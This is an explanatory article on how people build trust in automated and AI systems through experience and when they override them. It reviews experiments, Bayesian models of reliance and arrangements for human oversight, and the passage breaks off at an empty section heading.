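# Trust in automated systems built through experience, and human responsibility for overriding them

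## What it means to trust a machine and to override it

Trust in automated systems is a topic in psychology, engineering, economics and law. It concerns how far people who work with a machine go along with the decisions it proposes or carries out. Few of them can inspect how the machine works, so they judge it mainly by how well it has performed for them so far.

When a patient may be bleeding inside the skull, software can analyse the CT scan of the head, highlight suspect regions and give a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the images and decides, under time pressure, whether to treat. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to work out what a person supervising such software has to do. The risks they list are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

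When software proposes a diagnosis to a doctor, the proposal is a *recommendation*, which she may accept or reject. An *override* is a decision to reject or change the recommendation, for example by writing a different diagnosis. *Trust* is the doctor's expectation that the software will help her achieve her goal, here a correct diagnosis, while the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is what she does with the software, whatever she feels about it. *Calibration* is the match between her trust and the software's real reliability. If she expects it to be right nineteen times in twenty, and it is, her trust is well calibrated.

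### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The definition includes uncertainty because a doctor who could confirm the bleed at once would not need to trust the software. Vulnerability means that she, and even more her patient, stands to lose if the software is wrong. The question of trust arises only when a person depends on a machine for a goal of their own.

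Other researchers define trust as a readiness to act. The most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote was that of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a scheme from Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. They separated the two because a researcher who defined trust by behaviour would risk mistaking the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

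Suppose the doctor is alone on a night shift with a long queue of scans. She thinks the software is mediocre, but she has no time to study every image, so she approves what it proposes. She relies on it without trusting it, a possibility that Raees and Papangelis also note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Fear can have the same effect. Operators may accept an output because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves correct, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

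A senior neuroradiologist might think highly of the software and recommend it to any trainee, yet never open its result because he reads a scan in seconds and is confident in his own eye. He trusts the software but does not rely on it. Lee and See note more generally that people may lack the time to engage a machine they trust, or that the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak guide to whether people will use a machine, and especially to whether they will use it at the right moments.

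Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a machine can do, which may lead people to misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of the machine's abilities "distrust", which may lead people to leave a useful machine idle. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up part of the benefit.

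A single overall level of trust is too crude for a machine that does some jobs well and others badly, so Lee and See add two further properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability; it is poor when a large change in what the machine can do changes a person's trust only a little. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions of the machine. A doctor who trusts the haemorrhage software on large bleeds but doubts it on faint ones has more specific trust than a colleague who thinks it "pretty good", and she has a better idea of which results to double-check.

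### The four possible outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. In the case of the head scan the combinations look like this:

| | The doctor accepts it | The doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Correct reliance: the software flags a real bleed and the doctor treats it | Under-reliance: the software flags a real bleed and the doctor dismisses it as a false alarm |
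| **The recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance: the software misses a bleed and so does the doctor | Correct override: the software misses a bleed and the doctor finds it |

A doctor who is right to override a machine can still make the wrong decision. If the only question is whether there is a bleed, rejecting the machine's wrong answer leaves the right one. But when many diseases are possible, the doctor may reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another.

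How often people agree with a machine does not show which of these outcomes they reach. If software answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans and gets 90 right, a doctor who accepts every answer makes 90 correct diagnoses. A second doctor, who knows that the software errs one time in ten, overrides ten answers at random. On average he rejects nine right answers and one wrong one, and makes 82 correct diagnoses. A third overrides only the ten wrong answers and gets all 100 diagnoses right. The second and third doctors agree with the software equally often, and both may hold the same accurate estimate of its reliability. Calibrated trust in the machine as a whole is therefore not enough to make overrides useful, because a person also has to be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

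Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on this ability. Eight of them reported how often people agreed with the advice, which doesn't measure whether the advice was correct. Agreement can also overstate the machine's influence, since a doctor who spotted the bleed before she saw the software's score was not influenced by it. In 20 of the experiments, researchers therefore asked people for a decision before the advice and another after it. This let them identify people who started wrong and switched to correct advice, and people who started right and rejected wrong advice. But 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people or online crowd workers, who may treat a recommendation quite differently from a radiologist with a patient waiting.

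### Three arrangements of human involvement

The effect an override can have depends on when the person can make it. The EDPS defines human oversight, which EU law requires for high-risk AI systems, as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This definition covers several quite different jobs.

In the haemorrhage case, a person approves each decision, since the software's output does not affect the patient until a doctor acts on it. Amazon reportedly has a similar rule for computer code. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, says junior and mid-level engineers there need a more senior engineer to sign off changes made with AI. Approval gives the person the most power in principle, but in practice that power depends on having time for each case.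 The same column gives the example of military targeting, where machines have cut the time from hours to minutes or even seconds.

Approval can also become routine. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. According to the EDPS, officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output even when other evidence is available. But frequent agreement is weak evidence of automation bias because, as the 100 scans illustrate, it does not show how many of the ratings were wrong.

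A person can instead watch while the machine acts and step in when something looks wrong, as pilots do with an autopilot and drivers do with a semi-autonomous car. If the person does nothing, the machine carries on, so an override depends on noticing the problem in time. The person also cannot count on a warning. The EDPS points out that many systems cannot reliably detect when a situation is outside their limits, and it cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. According to Gaube and colleagues, the person watching needs the relevant information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is still feasible.

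In the loosest arrangement, a person only sets goals and audits results. This suits AI agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, research agents work overnight and return finished code by morning for engineers to review, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. An override here means rejecting finished work, which does not by itself reverse anything the agent did along the way.

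Auditing has the advantage of covering many decisions at once. Gaube and colleagues describe hospital staff who track the software's results over time and, when errors form a pattern, retrain it or limit its use to certain groups of patients. A doctor who sees one scan after another could easily miss such a pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore want hospitals to oversee both individual outputs and aggregate results.

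People also change how they oversee a machine as they gain experience. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reported that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, though The Decoder judged the increase small. Greater trust is one explanation for this shift from approving actions to watching the agent; The Decoder also mentions more ambitious tasks and steady improvement of the product.

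Putting a person in any of these positions does not ensure that they can do the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and interface messages urge users to "audit" and "double-check" outputs, but the products contain almost nothing to help them do so.

### From Fitts's list to AI agents

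The psychologist Paul Fitts gave an early answer to the question of what to leave to machines. In 1951 he edited an 84-page report on air traffic control, *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951), which contained eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. People came out ahead in six respects:

- detecting small amounts of light or sound
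- perceiving patterns in light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines came out ahead in five:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
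- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

Taken literally, the Fitts list means automating whatever machines do better and giving people the rest, but Fitts and his co-authors cautioned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future" (quoted in De Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). Software that finds bleeds in scans does pattern recognition, which the 1951 list included among the things people did better.

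Some critics reject the whole comparison. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to divide up, and Dekker later added that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unforeseen. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation, because the main reason to automate anything is still that the machine does it better. The two positions are compatible. Software may well detect more bleeds than a doctor does, but it still changes her work from reading scans to checking a machine's reading of them, which takes a different skill.

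Trust entered this research later. Lee and See report that Sheridan proposed in 1975, and again with Hennessy in 1984, that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. Since then, machines have come to work unattended for long stretches. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application in that time. A year later, in the METR evaluation group's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

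In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action by default. An automated check now allows or blocks actions, and the product returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A hospital that buys the haemorrhage software faces the same choice on a smaller scale, which raises three questions. How will its doctors come to trust the software through using it, and will that trust match the software's track record? Will the software assist the doctors or replace some of them? That depends partly on whether the doctors' overrides improve the diagnoses. And who should be responsible for the harm when a doctor rejects a correct recommendation?

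## How trust rises and falls with a machine's record

A doctor has some opinion of the haemorrhage software before she sees its first result, perhaps because colleagues have praised it or because she is wary of new machines. She expects a little more of it after it flags a real bleed and a little less after it misses one. Whether she relies on it for the next scan depends on that expectation and on how well she thinks she reads scans herself.

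Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information behind such an expectation: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. A new user knows the purpose and perhaps something of the process, but has not seen the machine perform. Hearsay can fill this gap, accurately or not. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after experiencing false alarms, but in a 1995 experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate offset this effect.

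Whether a person relies on a machine also affects what they can learn about it. Someone who distrusts a machine rarely uses it, so they see little of what it can do and have little reason to trust it more. Someone who trusts it highly checks it less often and may miss the occasional fault, so their trust keeps growing. Two people with slightly different first opinions can therefore end up with one using the machine for everything and the other for nothing. The effect is strongest for machines that act, because an operator who has switched a pump to manual control can't see what the automatic control would have done, while a doctor who ignores the software's score can still compare it with the final diagnosis.

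### Experiments in a simulated milk plant

Much of the research on this loop goes back to a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. In an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. Each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that made a pump respond inaccurately.

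Operators' trust in the pump rose slightly while it worked and fell sharply after each fault. Trust then took several trials to recover, and did not recover fully. When a fault persisted, trust declined until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. A faulty pump did not lower their trust in controllers that worked independently of it.

Lee and Moray fitted a model in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous one, on the plant's output and on whether a fault occurred. In its simplest form:

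T(t) = φ·T(t−1) + a·P(t) − b·F(t)

Here T is trust, P is performance, and F is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. The number φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old trust carries over. If φ were 0.8, a fault would still have 80% of its effect one trial later and about a third of it after five. Trust therefore has inertia, meaning that a single good trial does not undo the effect of a bad one.

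Whether operators ran the pumps by hand depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with the plant in which he also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. Broadly, people used the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when it did not. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. Part of that fit comes from the individual biases, which reflected how each person felt about automation in general.

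Self-confidence can mislead people even when they judge the machine correctly. In one study that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that performed exactly as well as they did. In another, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A doctor who knows that the software is right on 91% of scans will still override it too often if she wrongly believes she is right on 98%.

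In 1996 Muir and Moray reported two more experiments with a simulated process-control task. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it did not affect the system's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

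A harmless slip can be a reason to trust a machine less, because it can be evidence of a defect that will matter later. A doctor who notices that the software has labelled the left side of the brain as the right may well wonder what else it gets wrong, even though the diagnosis was correct. In these experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because operators can correct for an error that is always the same.

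### Does trust change with experience?

Muir and Moray also found that trust changed very little with experience, "with a few notable exceptions". This is odd if people learn to trust a machine by using it, and later work disputes the finding.

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the milk plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The original had six participants, all male engineering students. The new participants operated nine versions of the plant, four times each. The automatic pump delivered exactly the flow they requested, 10% more, or an amount that varied at random. The display showed the true flow, a figure 10% too high, or one with random error.

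With the accurate pump, average trust rose from 77.5 out of 100 on the first run to 81.7 on the fourth. Jieun Lee concluded that trust grows with experience, but the evidence is thin. It comes from nine people, because three others had let the plant crash. A Bayesian test comparing the first and fourth runs strongly favoured a difference, but a test of all four runs mildly favoured no effect. A rise of four points out of 100 is also close to "very little". According to the same thesis, trust in the original experiment also grew from run to run, except when the error was random. The two studies differ more in how they describe the ratings than in the ratings themselves.

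Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then tested their memory with 40 pairs of images, each containing one picture they had seen. For each pair, people chose an image, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group, and 82 in the 90% group. The groups did not differ significantly in their general inclination to trust machines, so their experience with the aid probably explains the gap.

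The results may differ because the studies began measuring trust at different points. Participants in the milk plant trained for at least seven sessions before the experiment, so their trust may have largely settled by then. Yang and colleagues started measuring after only four practice trials. Even after the 40th trial, people who had been more trusting of machines beforehand still trusted the aid more.

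Jieun Lee's replication also qualifies the finding about signs of incompetence, since a fault can only reduce trust if the operator notices it. Random errors in the display lowered overall trust from 83 to 75, but errors in the pump itself had no significant effect. Most participants hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. A second version with twelve engineering students, half of them women, produced the same pattern.

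FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists one attempt to repeat the 1996 study and records it as failed. The disagreement was limited, and mainly concerned what trust is based on. In the original, the best predictor of trust was at first faith in how the machine would cope in future, then dependability, and finally predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout.

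### A simple model of learning from a record

How much should a person's expectation change after each case? Suppose that the software has a fixed but unknown reliability r, the probability that it gets any one scan right, and that errors on different scans are independent. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe a person's uncertainty about r. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives each possible value of r a weight proportional to

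r^(α−1) · (1−r)^(β−1)

If the software then gets s scans right and f wrong, the probability of that record for a given r is proportional to r^s · (1−r)^f. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says to multiply the two expressions. The product is another Beta distribution, with parameters α + s and β + f. To update, one just adds successes to the first number and failures to the second. The expected reliability is

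(α + s) / (α + β + s + f)

The starting values of α and β work like successes and failures the person has already seen. A doctor with no idea how good the software is might start with α = β = 1, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 19 successes and 1 failure, she expects it to be right with probability 20/22, or about 91%. This is a little below the observed 95% because her starting values still affect the estimate after only 20 cases. A more sceptical colleague who starts with α = β = 5 would reach 24/30, or 80%, after the same 20 cases.

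A success on the next case would raise the first doctor's expectation only from 90.9% to 91.3%, but a failure would lower it to 87.0%. If she believes she reads 89% of scans correctly herself, that one failure is enough to make her prefer her own reading.

The Beta model counts every case equally, however old, so each new case matters less as the record grows. This is right for a machine that never changes. In Lee and Moray's equation, the influence of old events fades and a new fault always has the same immediate effect, so the equation adapts faster when a machine changes.

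### Where people depart from the model

In the picture-memory experiment, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Researchers often call this pattern a negativity bias, but giving failures more weight is not in itself a mistake, because a Bayesian would do it too. If a person expects a machine to be right 80% of the time, a failure is more surprising than a success and should move that expectation four times as far. Yang and colleagues found a ratio of about three, though the comparison is only rough because a trust rating is not a probability.

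Better evidence of a bias would show that failures affect trust more than equally surprising successes do. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each worked with an AI assistant on ten grammar problems, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about images. After each problem, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. When the researchers accounted for how far each result differed from what people expected, people were somewhat less likely to change their estimate after a success than after a failure. This fits a negativity bias, though the researchers point out that people who already gave high estimates had little room to raise them.

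In the same data, 67.3% of the estimates stayed exactly the same after feedback. This is a larger departure from the Beta model, under which every case should shift the expectation at least slightly. People were more likely to revise an estimate when the result was further from what they expected. Rounding may explain some of the unchanged estimates, since few people would bother to move a slider from 80 to 81. But the people who never moved it in 30 trials ended up less well calibrated. Their final estimates were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others.

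People also judge advice by how things turn out, which psychologists call outcome bias. When the aid in the picture task gave wrong advice to someone whose first answer was right, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one, although the advice was equally bad in both cases. There was no such difference when the advice was correct. However, the people who ended up wrong had also abandoned their own correct answer to follow the aid, so they may have lost more trust partly because the aid had misled them.

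The doctor may therefore learn least from the software's worst errors when she is doing her job best. If it misses a bleed that she then catches, no harm follows and she may forgive the miss, even though it is just as much evidence about the software's reliability as one that reaches the patient.

Another bias is the contrast effect, in which people judge one thing by comparison with another. Job interviewers, for example, rate a candidate partly against the previous ones. Someone who has just seen the software spot a very faint bleed might be less impressed when it spots an obvious one. Yang and colleagues tested a different comparison, between the aid's advice and the person's own first answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person had been wrong and by 1.2 when they had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the person had been right, but that difference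 could easily be due to chance.

This second kind of contrast may be sensible. The simple Beta model treats all cases as equally difficult, but a machine that succeeds where a person fails has probably solved a harder problem. It has also been more useful, since advice that only confirms a correct answer doesn't improve the decision.

The order of successes and failures also affects trust, although in the Beta model 19 successes and one failure give the same result in any order. Lee and See report that trust holds up better when a machine starts out reliable and becomes less so than when it starts out unreliable and improves. In an extreme case, researchers at Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab gave people an automated aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and trust kept falling to the end. If reliability rose steadily, the trust of a person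 who followed the Beta model from a uniform start would have risen from 50% to about 75%. It would have stayed well below the aid's final reliability because the early failures still count.

The researchers think people decided early on that the aid was not worth considering and stopped checking whether it was right. The experiment gave them no direct feedback on the aid's performance, so they had to judge it for themselves. If they had seen a running score, they might have started considering the aid again.

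### What a clean record can hide

Even a perfect Bayesian can't learn much about rare failures from a short record. Suppose that the haemorrhage software fails on one scan in 200. The probability that it gets all of the next 100 scans right is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so most doctors who use it for 100 scans won't see it fail.

About 30% of doctors will see exactly one failure in their 100 scans, and about 9% will see two or more. Starting from a uniform prior, a doctor who saw no failures expects the software to be right 99.0% of the time, a doctor who saw one expects 98.0%, and a doctor who saw two expects 97.1%. The first doctor therefore expects about one error in 100 scans and the last expects nearly three, although they used the same software and reasoned correctly.

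Much worse software can also produce a clean record. Software that fails on average once in 50 scans has a 13% chance of getting through 100 without an error. To rule out a failure rate of one in 200 or more with 95% confidence, a doctor would need about 600 scans without a failure. A hospital can reach that number much sooner by pooling its doctors' results, which is another reason for the aggregate monitoring that Gaube and colleagues recommend.

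A doctor who has seen software read 100 scans correctly may also have less evidence that it catches bleeds than that number suggests. If only one scan in ten shows a bleed, the software has had about ten chances to miss one, and the other 90 scans show only that it rarely raises a false alarm. Software that misses a tenth of all bleeds would still have about a 35% chance of catching all ten.

### When the machine or the task changes

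All these calculations assume the software stays the same. Suppose the first doctor has seen her 19 successes and 1 failure when the manufacturer releases a new version, which fails on its first scan. If she treats it as the same machine, her expectation falls from 91% to 87%. If she discards the old record and starts again from a uniform prior, her expectation after the failure is 33%. She could also compromise by keeping 91% as her best guess but giving it the weight of only 5 cases instead of 22. The failure then lowers her expectation to 76%.

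She can't use the model to decide which of these to choose, because the right weight depends on how much the new version resembles the old one. The manufacturer may have corrected a spelling mistake in the menu or replaced the whole program. An update can also improve the software on average while making it worse on some of the scans where she had learned to trust it. If the old version struggled with faint bleeds and the new one sometimes misses large ones, her habit of double-checking the faint ones won't catch the new errors.

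Lee and See use the term *temporal specificity* for how closely trust follows changes in what a machine can do. When it is low, trust lags behind those changes. The Dalhousie experiment shows how people can miss an improvement because they have stopped looking. People might also miss a deterioration, since Muir and Moray's operators paid least attention to the automation they trusted most.

The same problem arises when the task changes but the software does not. A good record on adults' scans may be little guide to how well a system reads children's. In the milk plant, people judged separate controllers separately, but their distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same controller. An AI assistant that answers questions about grammar, travel and images in the same window may seem to its user like a single component. Biswas and colleagues note that a user who sees such a system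 do well at one task may carry high expectations over to a very different one.

People can draw these distinctions better if they know when a machine is likely to fail. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots who knew that an aircraft predictor was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between its output and the raw data. In another, air traffic controllers trusted their decision aids more appropriately after training on how reliable the aids were in different situations. Release notes that list the kinds of scan on which a new version performs differently could similarly help doctors before they have their own experience with it.

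## When experience teaches people which recommendations to reject

The Beta model describes how a doctor might learn the haemorrhage software's average reliability from its record, but to override it usefully, the doctor must also be able to tell a bad result from a good one. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) point out that research on trust mostly explains how people come to trust a system, and rarely how they could judge whether a particular recommendation is worth following.

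Two rates help distinguish learning to tell right recommendations from wrong ones from learning to trust the system less overall. The *hit rate* is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of wrong ones that she accepts. If the doctor learns only that the software is worse than she thought, she will accept fewer right and wrong results, and both rates will fall. She can raise her hit rate and lower her false alarm rate only by telling right results from wrong ones.

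### Accepting without checking

Suppose the software clears a scan and the doctor, who has thirty more waiting, accepts the result without looking at the images. The patient goes home whether the software was right or missed a small bleed, so the doctor sees no difference. A patient with a missed bleed may turn up days later at a different hospital. Most of the errors the doctor knows about are therefore ones she caught herself.

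People seem to fill such gaps with guesses. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) gave people feedback on only some of their decisions and found that what they learned was partly reconstructed from their general knowledge of the task. Three further experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* supported the more specific idea that people remember a case without feedback as if it had the outcome they considered most likely. Someone who trusts a machine would therefore probably remember its recommendation as correct when they never learned the outcome.

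This could distort the doctor's estimate a good deal. Say the software is right on 90 of 100 scans. She checks 20 of them, finds 18 correct results and 2 wrong ones, and accepts the other 80 unchecked. Based on a uniform prior and the 20 checked scans alone, she would expect the software to be right 86% of the time. If she also counts the 80 unchecked scans as successes, although the software was wrong on eight of them, she will expect 97%.

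Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback did not impair performance in their task, perhaps because people guessed the missing outcomes well. The doctor's guesses are riskier because they depend on her trust in the software and then reinforce that trust.

Trust also affects how many gaps there are, since people check a machine less when they trust it more. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes that trust reduces checking only when a task is "copyable", meaning that a person can complete it correctly by repeating the assistant's verdict. Approving a yes-or-no diagnosis of a bleed is copyable, but if the software asked the doctor to mark where the bleed is, she would have to look at the scan. Simulations support the theory, but no experiment has tested it yet.

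Overrides can also hide outcomes. A loan officer who rejects an applicant the software recommended never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people get feedback on every recommendation and when they get none. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

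In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's first answer | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
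| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Confident and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Confident and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Confident | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People followed a good adviser much more than a bad one when they received feedback. Without it, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed, but in the third the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and found the same pattern.

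The 67% is less encouraging than it looks, because in the last conversation of the third experiment every adviser argued for a wrong answer, including the one that had always been right before. Participants who had learned from feedback that their adviser was reliable therefore gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had the same adviser and no feedback. They applied what they had learned about the adviser's overall reliability to the one case where it was wrong, and they had little chance to do better because they had never seen it fail.

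People without feedback could evidently spot some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But those who had heard four wrong answers in a row were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

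People's ability to spot a bad argument also depended on their initial confidence. Across all four experiments, when participants were 90% sure of their first answer, the language model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive if it argued for the truth than if it argued for a falsehood. When they were 50% sure, the difference was only about 1 point. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when they are worst at noticing that the advice is wrong. High confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

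Some participants followed advisers they did not trust. In the first experiment, people gave the adviser that was always wrong a reliability rating of 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its answer at the end.

The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and with the human's answer 65% of the time. Models were already more persuasive in the first conversation, where people who disagreed with their adviser switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. A good record made models much more persuasive but made no significant difference for humans, who persuaded people in 51% of final conversations after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one.

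This doesn't show that people would trust software over an experienced colleague. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue for an answer they had rejected. The model's messages were also about four times as long as theirs.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high, and that people mostly lose it when they see errors rather than build it up. This fits the high success rates in the first conversation, although in one of their comparisons a perfect record seemed to raise the model's success somewhat, from 74% to 90%. The participants had no financial reason to get the answers right, and their adviser was trying to persuade them. A doctor has more at stake, and her software isn't instructed to argue for a wrong diagnosis.

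### Learning what a confidence score means

People need some cue to tell which recommendations to reject. Many systems provide a confidence score with each output, but the scores are often miscalibrated. Software might report 90% confidence on scans where it is right only 70% of the time. A person who saw enough of its results could learn to treat a score of 90% as a 70% chance of being right.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which recommendations to reject. Each of 200 people completed 50 trials in a row. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was.

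The two colours had the same number of dots and the AI was right half the time, so neither looking harder nor knowing the AI's overall reliability could help. People could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant, which makes this an unusually clean test of the second skill.

| How confidence related to accuracy | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
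|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best strategy was to accept only answers with more than 75% confidence. People learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. At first they accepted 62% of the wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19% of them and 92% of the right ones.

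Participants found the reversed confidence scores much harder. They began below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that a recommendation was correct. Most learned that it meant the opposite, but 44% of this group were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model of how a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v that it is right:

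log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust, and w is how much weight the person gives to the score. If w is zero, they ignore it. If w is negative, they read it backwards. After each trial, g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise, g − v:

change in b = k · (g − v)

change in w = m · (g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

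Here k and m are learning rates, which vary from person to person and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

People started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so when the AI reported 80% confidence, they expected it to be right with a probability of about 83%. Among people who eventually mastered the reversed scores, m after an error averaged 0.50. For them, one error at 80% confidence would cut w from 0.69 to about 0.12, and a second would make it negative. Among those who did not master the scores, m averaged only 0.015, and the same error would leave w at 0.67. By the end, their w was close to zero, meaning they had stopped believing the scores but had not learned to use them.

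These participants had more errors to learn from than most users do. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 trials. A doctor whose software fails on one scan in 200 would need about 5,000 scans to see that many.

An explanation can act as a cue, like a confidence score, and some evidence suggests that its usefulness also depends on feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people working with AI with the better of the two working alone. In studies that gave people explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by about 0.3 standard deviations. In studies that gave both, it did better by about the same amount, though the uncertainty range for that estimate included zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave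 any feedback on outcomes, and none compared people with and without it, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

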